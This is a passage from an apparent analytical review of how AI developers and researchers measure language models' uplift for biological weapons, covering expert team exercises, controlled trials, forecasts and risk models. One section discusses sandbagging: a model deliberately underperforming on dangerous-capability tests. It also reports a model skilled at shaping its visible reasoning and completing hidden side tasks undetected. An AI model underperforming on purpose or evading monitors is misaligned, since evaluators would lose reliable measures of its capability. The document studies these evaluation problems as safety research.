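In these exercises, biologists use the model for 16 hours to solve a research problem, and independent experts grade the result. Each biologist has a partner who is skilled at using language models. The problems have beneficial aims, such as defending against a disease, but require the same sort of planning as a harmful project. Some teams include specialists in the subject, and others have only general biologists. The central question for CB-2 is whether the model can supply expertise that its users lack, and it may be doing so if the generalists do as well as the specialists.

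In June 2026, six biologists worked with Mythos 5 on a problem in plant biology. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic called this exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have reached CB-2.

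It repeated the problem with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, the company that ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists had largely closed the gap. Specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details that the model missed.

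Mythos 5.1, the newer model, thus produced a weaker signal on the same problem. It may have been no better at this kind of work, but with five or six teams, the difference could easily come from who happened to take part.

The November exercise with Mythos 5.2 was larger, with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. The estimate for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model, was 8.4 days. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and 14 said so in the other.

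Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made the teams about seven times faster. However, no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model helped people produce a lot of work quickly, but the graders doubted that most of it could be carried out. A specialist team wrote the highest-rated report, which suggests that expertise still helped.

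Of the three estimates of 72.5, 8.4 and 15 days, only the last two can be compared, and they suggest a substantial improvement from one model to the next. Both are graders' guesses about how long the work would have taken, since nobody did it without the model. The lower figures after the 72.5 don't show that models got much worse after June, because that estimate comes from a different problem. It also assumed people working without any AI tools, whereas the estimate of 15 days assumed only that they did not have Mythos 5.2.

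### The CB-2 judgement

CB-2 is the threshold for which Anthropic still relies partly on its models' limited capabilities, and its confidence in those limits has fallen quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give any uplift to well-resourced groups working on novel weapons. Four months later, it wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up such groups and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

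Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2, though it called this "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. Under the threshold's new wording, a model could help experts a great deal without crossing it. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

This verdict rests mainly on flaws that experts found in the models. Red-teamers who used Mythos 5.1 said that it rarely came up with new ideas and kept returning to the same design, however they prompted it. It built on whatever approach the user suggested, even a poor one. Its first plans were too optimistic, and it readily revised them when somebody objected, so only users who knew what to question caught its errors. Reviewers also found guesses presented as firm figures and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

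These weaknesses are obstacles, but they change from one model version to the next. In June, red-teamers complained that Mythos 5 invented citations. By September, Mythos 5.1 almost never did so, though it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. In November, Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, such as citing work that was only loosely relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations. These errors take more expertise to notice than invented citations. That may protect against misuse by people without expertise, but a team of recent PhDs could catch many of them.

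Experts also disagree about how much the models help. In September, Anthropic asked experts to rate uplift on a scale from 0, for no more help than a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means that the model saved experts meaningful time. Two chemists judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, as they had judged Mythos 5, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, which is part of the evidence against CB-2. But there were only three chemists and their ratings covered most of the scale, so replacing one of them could have changed the result.

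Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the decision depended too heavily on the subjective opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. They also thought Anthropic might have given the model too little computing power in the sequence design test, where they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risk judgement, although it had brought in outside evaluators for other risks.

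The larger November exercise partly answers the complaint about numbers, but not the one about independence. Outside experts graded the teams' work, but Anthropic decided what the grades meant for CB-2. This matters because the threshold has no set score. Mowshowitz agreed with the November verdict too, but wanted to know what result would have changed it. He doubted that this method would catch a decisive improvement before it happened.

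His doubt seems justified. A developer can always find some remaining weakness in a model and, without a standard set in advance, can call it disqualifying. Anthropic's reasons are specific and plausible, and two sets of outside readers found the conclusion reasonable. But those reasons support a claim about only one model at a time, and the evidence would look much the same if a model were about to cross the threshold.

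### How tests understate ability

A controlled comparison within the sequence design test shows how much a score can depend on the testing conditions. In the standard version, a model started from scratch, with two hours of computing time and a limit of one million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models process. In the other version, the same model received eight reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, with their scores, and had 24 hours and two million tokens. Each model made eight attempts in each version.

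Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did better in the second version on every measure except the accuracy of their predictions across all sequences. Mythos 5.1 improved on that measure too. The weights were the same in both versions, so the standard test had understated what these models could do. The second version introduced extra time, extra tokens and earlier reports all at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. The results give some support to the outside reviewers' concern about limited computing power.

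Giving models more resources does not always help. In the other test built with Dyno, models predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Several earlier models did worse when they also received training data from a related virus than with reasoning alone, apparently because the data misled them. Mythos 5 did about equally well either way. A tester who tried only the version with extra data would have underestimated those earlier models.

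Testing a helpful-only model can introduce a different error by understating what the finished model can do. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. It suspects that the weaknesses its red-teamers reported were somewhat worse in this version than in the finished model. Those weaknesses are the main reason Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and the company says this problem modestly reduces its confidence in that judgment.

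Ordinary technical faults can lower scores too. Failed calls to software tools slightly reduced Opus 4.8's results before Anthropic noticed and fixed the problem. Teams in the November exercise reported significant operational problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from Mythos 5.2 itself. Someone using the same model with better software later would not have those problems. Anthropic expects better prompts and tools to fix some weaknesses, such as losing track of a user's constraints during a long session, but it found that the lack of new ideas persisted even after sustained effort.

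Sandbagging would be harder to correct than refusal because the model would be hiding what it can do. Testers can see a refusal and exclude it from the score or switch to a helpful-only model, but a deliberately mediocre answer looks like an honest failure. The models that refused the screening task in *ABC-Bench* could evidently recognise a dangerous request even when the prompt concealed its purpose. A model would need the same skill to sandbag selectively, though nothing in that experiment suggests that these models sandbagged.

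Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the company also found that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without being detected. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no sandbagging is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a model that was bad at concealment.

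Tests may also overstate danger. Anthropic points out that models often do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks with clear measures of success, and that getting good science out of them still takes expertise in both the subject and the model. In the team exercises, every biologist had a partner who specialised in using language models, which many attackers would not have. Anthropic also could not test Mythos 5's biological designs before launch, so it does not know how many would have worked.

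## Controlled trials with people

In the exercises with expert teams, nobody attempted the problem without a model, so graders had to guess how long the work would otherwise have taken. A controlled trial measures this instead. Researchers divide similar people, usually at random, into a *treatment group* that works with a model and a *control group* that works without one. Graders then compare the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. In most trials on biological weapons, both groups can search the internet, so the difference between their results is the model's uplift over ordinary online research.

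One group can still end up with abler people by chance, especially when the groups are small. Researchers therefore report a *confidence interval*, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A *null result* means that the trial detected no clear difference. The model may not have helped, or the trial may have been too small to detect that it did. A trial's *power* is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size.

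People often call all these experiments "uplift studies". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids such labels because they leave out the study's design, what it measures and the direction of the effect. This can mislead readers, because published uplift figures include ratios of average scores on a written plan, ratios of the numbers of people who finished a laboratory task, and ratios of odds, and a "twofold uplift" means something different in each case.

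### Two studies of models from 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early planning exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to draft plans for imagined biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with one of two language models as well. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that each group had up to 80 hours, that judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale of viability, and that plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. The difference was not statistically significant.

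With only fifteen plans split between three conditions, the trial could detect only a very large effect, since one unusually good team could shift a group's average. The teams also used models with their normal refusals, so the result could reflect limited capability, the safeguards, or both.

A week later, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 in addition to the internet. Everyone completed five written research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

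Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. It did not save either group any time. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. OpenAI noted that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

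The experts may have gained more than the students because of the model they used rather than their expertise. They had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The study also had about 25 people in each group, so it could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI also questioned whether significance tests suit safety testing. Scientists designed them mainly to prevent false alarms, but missing a danger may be the worse mistake. This is a good argument against treating "not significant" as "safe", though it gives developers no rule for deciding how large an uncertain effect has to be before it matters. Walsh argued that neither the RAND study nor OpenAI's was conclusive, and that both were more useful as guides to designing better research.

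### Anthropic's planning trials and the 2.8 threshold

By 2025 the models had improved and the trial results had changed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the two-day planning trial of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as one of several with the same design. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through two contracting firms, and that Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. That index covers seven developers but lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study 18 months earlier.

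Anthropic published average scores for three groups, with a margin of error for each of the two that had a model. Dividing the ends of each range by the control group's 25% gives a rough range for the uplift. (The published ratios differ slightly from what the rounded scores give.)

| Resources | Average score | Range of scores | Uplift | Range of uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Internet only | 25% | – | – | – |
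| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 31–53% | 1.70 | 1.2–2.1 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 50–76% | 2.53 | 2.0–3.0 |

The rule-out threshold of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70% when the control group scores 25%. Opus 4's average of 2.5 was below the threshold, but its range extended above it. A strict reading of the threshold would have ruled out the dangerous capability, even though the evidence was too imprecise to distinguish 2.5 from 2.8. Sonnet 4's entire range was well below the threshold.

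These ranges are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the control group's score, which is also an average from 8 to 10 people. If a larger control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's score of 63% would have met the threshold of 2.8 times the control score. Chance differences in who took part could easily shift the average by that much. The conclusion about Sonnet 4 is more certain, because even the top of its range, 53%, would reach the threshold only if the control group's true average were about 19% or lower. The difference mattered in practice because in February 2026 Sonnet 4 was still the most capable model that Anthropic kept under its lighter protections, whereas it had released Opus 4 under stronger ones.

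The Opus 4 group averaged 63% even though every plan contained critical failures, because the rubric gave credit for each correct part. A single wrong part can ruin a real project, but a plan with fewer critical failures leaves its author less to correct.

Another weakness of a ratio threshold is that it becomes harder to reach as the control group's score rises, because nobody can score more than 100%. If the control group scores 25%, the maximum possible uplift is fourfold. If it scores above 36%, no model can reach a 2.8-fold uplift, even one that helps everybody write a perfect plan. The control group's score rises when participants know more biology or the internet becomes more useful.

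Later trials are harder to compare with the Opus 4 trial because they used more qualified people instead of novices. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as without it. This ratio is lower than the one for Opus 4, but that does not necessarily mean Opus 4.5 was less helpful, because experts would probably have done better than novices without any model. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with the model again did much better than an internet-only group, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

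### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone who can write a plan may not be able to carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, so the tasks left little room for a model to help. The company helped to fund a larger trial.

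That trial took place between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of experience in the main laboratory techniques. About half came from biological fields. After a short course on using language models, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions.

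Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 77 could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but the organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and no technical instruction, so they had to find their own methods and materials for five tasks. The tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless substitutes. Staff assessed the results without knowing who had used a model.

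Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded in all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

The interval is wide because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

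Other measurements from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference was just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059, where the usual cutoff is 0.05). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Across the whole trial, people with models finished this task about six days sooner. However, when researchers examine several tasks and subgroups, one result may be significant by chance.

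Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21. The researchers also combined the results in a statistical model, which estimated that a person with AI assistance would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. Together, these results suggest that the models of mid-2025 helped modestly, and they make a very large effect on the average task unlikely.

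### Novices at a computer

A second large study tested mostly the same generation of models on work that people could complete without a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 biology novices for a project by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, worked through sets of biology questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

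Across eight sets of tasks, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and Chan and colleagues repeat the description in their review. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are the number of successes for each failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 and 17% means odds of about 1 to 5. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large effect, and the confidence interval excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no benefit.

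On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. Assisted novices also beat the experts on two of the three other question sets that had an expert baseline. Models working alone often outscored assisted novices. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49%, and novices who could consult them scored 25%. Many participants would have scored higher by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

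Models produced no uplift in one exercise, a long virology task where novices averaged 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suspect this removed most of the benefit, because a model helps less when the user already has the best source. The result is also harder to interpret because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused requests.

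The study has weaknesses that its narrow confidence interval does not capture. The many responses to the question sets came from only ten people, who alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one. Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they were better at using AI than many other biology novices would be.

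The models' safeguards seem to have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the safeguards, though some of these participants may never have asked for anything they were meant to block. Still, the finding means that the uplift in this study came from models in roughly the form the public could use.

### Why the effects are larger on paper

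Part of the difference between the two 2026 studies comes from the kind of work they tested. A person answering a written question can submit what the model wrote. In the computer-based study, four out of five participants with models got direct answers to key questions, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Such a test largely measures the model rather than the person. In a laboratory, the person must still recognise healthy cells, keep samples free of contamination and handle small volumes accurately. Both groups in the Active Site study rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because these skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

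Novices also had trouble getting good advice out of the models and judging it. Although the models could analyse photographs of an experiment, 40% of the Active Site participants with access to them never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

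Novices in the computer-based study lost points by relying on the models too little, while many in the laboratory study followed wrong advice. These results are compatible if the benefit of deferring to a model depends on how often it is right. If models become more accurate, users who cannot judge their advice will be misled less often by following it, and their lack of expertise will be less of a barrier to misuse.

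Differences in scoring also exaggerate the contrast. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit for incomplete plans, whereas Active Site's main outcome counted only people who finished all three core tasks. When Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress, they found consistent signs of a benefit. Graders can also favor longer answers. OpenAI noticed that answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and more detailed, and wondered whether participants without the model had written down less of what they found.

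The main laboratory result is based on nine successes. Its confidence interval extends to 2.62, so it includes the uplift of 2.53 that Anthropic measured for written plans. The outcomes are too different to compare directly, but the laboratory trial does not contradict the planning trial. It was too small to determine whether uplift of that size carries over to practical work.

### How much protection does inexperience give?

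Tacit knowledge includes skills such as judging by eye whether an experiment is going well. If these skills take years of supervised practice to acquire, a novice with an excellent model would still fail, and the capability limit would last as long as models could offer only words and pictures. Some took Active Site's result as support for this view, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

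A later analysis of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), partly supports the second explanation. It examined one task in which participants first had to choose which materials to combine and how, a decision they could make entirely at a computer. In the group with models, 60 people got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

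However, many of those 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt, and found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. This made the success rate at the practical stage 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). The models made frequent errors in the transcripts, including at this stage.

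The 41% success rate may be too high for novices in general, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. 17 of the 29 still failed, so practical difficulties remained a serious obstacle. But about half of the people who started this task went wrong on a problem that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This suggests that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift, although better advice in a transcript does not guarantee that a person would follow it successfully.

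Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a barrier. Results from Active Site's control group offer some support. More than half of its members learned to grow cells using only the internet, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Five of the 76 members completed all three core tasks in eight weeks with neither a teacher nor a model.

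OpenAI found in 2024 that detailed information on dangerous biology was already easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological terrorism has been rare. It concluded that laboratory access and relevant expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck than information. Attacks may also be rare because few people want to carry them out, so the historical record cannot establish how hard the practical work is.

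The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some procedures, and let people attempt the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But an attacker could practise for more than eight weeks, work with others, or pay somebody who already had the skills. Inexperience seems to be a real barrier, but ordinary practice can reduce it, and it would be unwise to assume that it will last as AI models' advice improves.

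### What a null result can support

A developer making an inability argument could cite the Active Site trial as evidence that its model does not give novices much practical help. The trial is better evidence than a question set because it measured what people managed to do. But it supports only a narrow claim about models from the summer of 2025, people with almost no laboratory experience, and a period of eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

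By the time such a trial is complete, better models are available. In a post published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. The newest Claude model in the trial was Opus 4.1, but Anthropic's strongest model was Opus 4.6 when Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

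A trial can also underestimate the models it does test, because people may take months to learn to use a new model well and other companies may build tools that make it more useful. METR suggests this as one possible reason why trials and question sets give different results. The trial could also have overestimated uplift, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory, but improvements in models, tools and users' skills would all tend to increase uplift after the trial ended.

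The choice of participants limits the claim further. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with roughly that level of training. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but they could test this on only one task, and nearly all of their participants had very little experience. The trial also provides little evidence about expert teams. A trial with experts would be much harder to run, because they are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new research.

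Cost is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, while leading biology question sets cost an estimated $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing another model with the same participants would add little. The post recommends running large trials about every six months, possibly funded jointly by several companies, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model can be trusted.

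That schedule suits only hosted models, because their developers can still strengthen safeguards if a trial shows that the model helps people more than expected. A few months of higher risk may then be tolerable. But the safeguards must already exist, because reliable ones take months to build, so the METR post recommends that companies develop them before a trial shows they are needed. A null result might justify applying them more lightly for a time, but it would be a poor reason not to build them.

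The control group's results should stay useful for longer than the comparison between groups because they do not depend on any model. Experts disagreed before the trial about how much novices could do in a laboratory on their own, and future studies now have a measured baseline. A clearly positive result would also stay useful for longer than a null one. If a trial found that one model gave novices substantial practical help, developers would have good reason to expect the same of its successors, but a trial that found no help would not show what effect the next model would have.

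## Expert forecasts and risk models

A trial can measure how many novices finish a laboratory task with a model's help, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die in one. Some researchers therefore ask experts how likely a disaster is, while others break an attack into steps, estimate each one, and multiply the estimates.

### What forecasters expected, and what happened

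The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute recruited 46 experts, most of them with doctorates, and 22 *superforecasters*, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two.

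Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave a new estimate for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had shown a particular capability in early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and raised it to 1.5% if a model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

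The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is not purely an estimate of the harm such a model would do, because someone who imagines that AI reached this level by early 2026 may also infer that progress is fast in general and that the models of 2028 will be much better still.

The participants were well placed to judge when a model would match the top team, but most did not expect it until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched it.

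A later panel, by contrast, overestimated how well novices with models would do at practical work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with models would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. For novices without models, the median forecast was 12%, and 6.6% completed the tasks. The virologists' median forecast for the group with models was the least accurate, at 40%, but the panel was too small to show that they were worse forecasters than the others.

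Forecasters thus underestimated how quickly test scores would rise and overestimated how soon models would help with laboratory work. This casts doubt on the 1.5% figure, because it is an estimate of epidemic risk based directly on a test score and so depends on how well that score predicts practical help.

The later panel also gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028, even though models had already passed the virology test. Based on the earlier experts' conditional forecast, the figure should have been closer to 1.5%. The panels were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but Parry and colleagues defined the disaster slightly more broadly, which should have raised their figure. Perhaps the respondents had not noticed the test result, or a high score seemed less alarming once models had achieved it and no disaster had followed.

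Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among them, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The estimates also moved closer together, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts, so some of that agreement may be conformity.

The panel thought a different result would matter. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, its median risk estimate would be 0.7%. If half succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%. But the panel expected only 7% of novices with models to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Given the missed forecast on virology scores, it would be unwise to plan around such a slow rise.

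### GovAI's method

An overall probability does not reveal which assumption produced it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, sets out each assumption separately. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. His formula is

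expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

where *A* is the number of people with the education and money to try, *L* is the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles such as DNA screening and the police. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, *E* is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

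Righetti connects this to capability tests by imagining two results. In one randomised trial, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months. In another, it helps them write attack plans that national security judges score 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's planning exercise. The table shows his central estimates, with an arrow where he changes an estimate for this scenario.

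| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *A*, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*, laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| *O*, operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*, attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

His summary table has 33% instead of 26% for *O*, which makes little difference to the results. He sets *E* at 20% and *D* at 2.5 million for every group, then runs the formula many times, drawing each input from a range. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to about 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped to identify a more dangerous virus, expected deaths would reach 52,000.

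Multiplying the central values by hand attributes about three quarters of the baseline risk to PhDs, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for about 60% of the risk. A capability limit that holds for graduates therefore reduces risk mainly by keeping a very large group incapable of an attack, even though hardly any of its members would ever want to carry one out.

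### Which inputs matter most

Righetti assumes that graduates and others would be twice as likely to try once they knew AI improved their chances. No capability test measures this increase in attempts. If *R* stayed at its baseline values, nearly half of the increase in risk would disappear.

His sensitivity analysis shows the same pattern. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to make an attempt rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Raising both takes the figure above 100,000. The estimate multiplies these two numbers, and even a very precise measurement of laboratory uplift would give a developer only one of them.

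The evidence is best for the number of people, which he estimates from degree and wealth statistics, and for the severity of epidemics, where he can use records of natural ones. His estimate of deaths still ranges from 100,000 to 10 million, because rare, enormous epidemics strongly affect the average. The evidence is weakest on who would try and whether a release would spread. Experts are split on whether any known design could start an epidemic. For that input, he relied heavily on private conversations and withheld details for security reasons, which is sensible but means outsiders can't check it.

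He also estimates how long attackers persist, which affects how many would give up if safeguards delayed them. From past terrorist plots and the institute's survey, he concludes that about half of those still trying give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would continue to three months and 16% to six. On these figures, safeguards that extended a project from three months to six would lead half of the remaining attackers to give up. However, most of the plots involved guns or explosives, and he could check the estimated dropout pattern only against things like gym membership and New Year's resolutions.

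Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own figures. Their median estimate of annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. These figures were a little lower than the original estimates, but the proportional increase was similar. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. The agreement between medians also supports the original estimates less than it seems to, because the reviewers had read a draft with the reasoning behind those estimates before giving their own.

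### Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic applied a similar chain of probabilities to well-resourced groups that might develop novel weapons. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that each group makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases it.

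Multiplying these figures gives a probability of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. The overall estimates he reports range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. These are ten times higher at both ends, which would be consistent with about ten groups.

He thinks several of the inputs are too low. Large states have run weapons programmes before, so he would expect many more attempts if they believed they could succeed. He calls the estimated chance of use or release "crazy low", especially for accidents. He also asks how many attempts each group gets, and suggests that the odds of success should depend on how much AI helps.

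His point about attempts seems the strongest, because the same interaction drives Righetti's results. A group that expects to succeed is more likely to try, so a model that raises the chance of success should also raise the chance of an attempt. Raising the chance of an attempt from 10% to 50%, with everything else at the top of Anthropic's range, would increase the risk from 1 in 50 per decade to about 1 in 10.

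Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed its substantial uncertainty, according to a news story on the trading platform Webull. "Low" can only describe the probability. The top of the range is a one in 50 chance per decade, or 0.2% a year, of an event at least as deadly as COVID-19. COVID-19 killed about 15 million people, so this implies at least 30,000 expected deaths a year, whether or not AI contributes to the event. thezvi considers that probability too low, and objects to treating the top of a range as cautious when the model behind it may be wrong.

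### Too few events to check against

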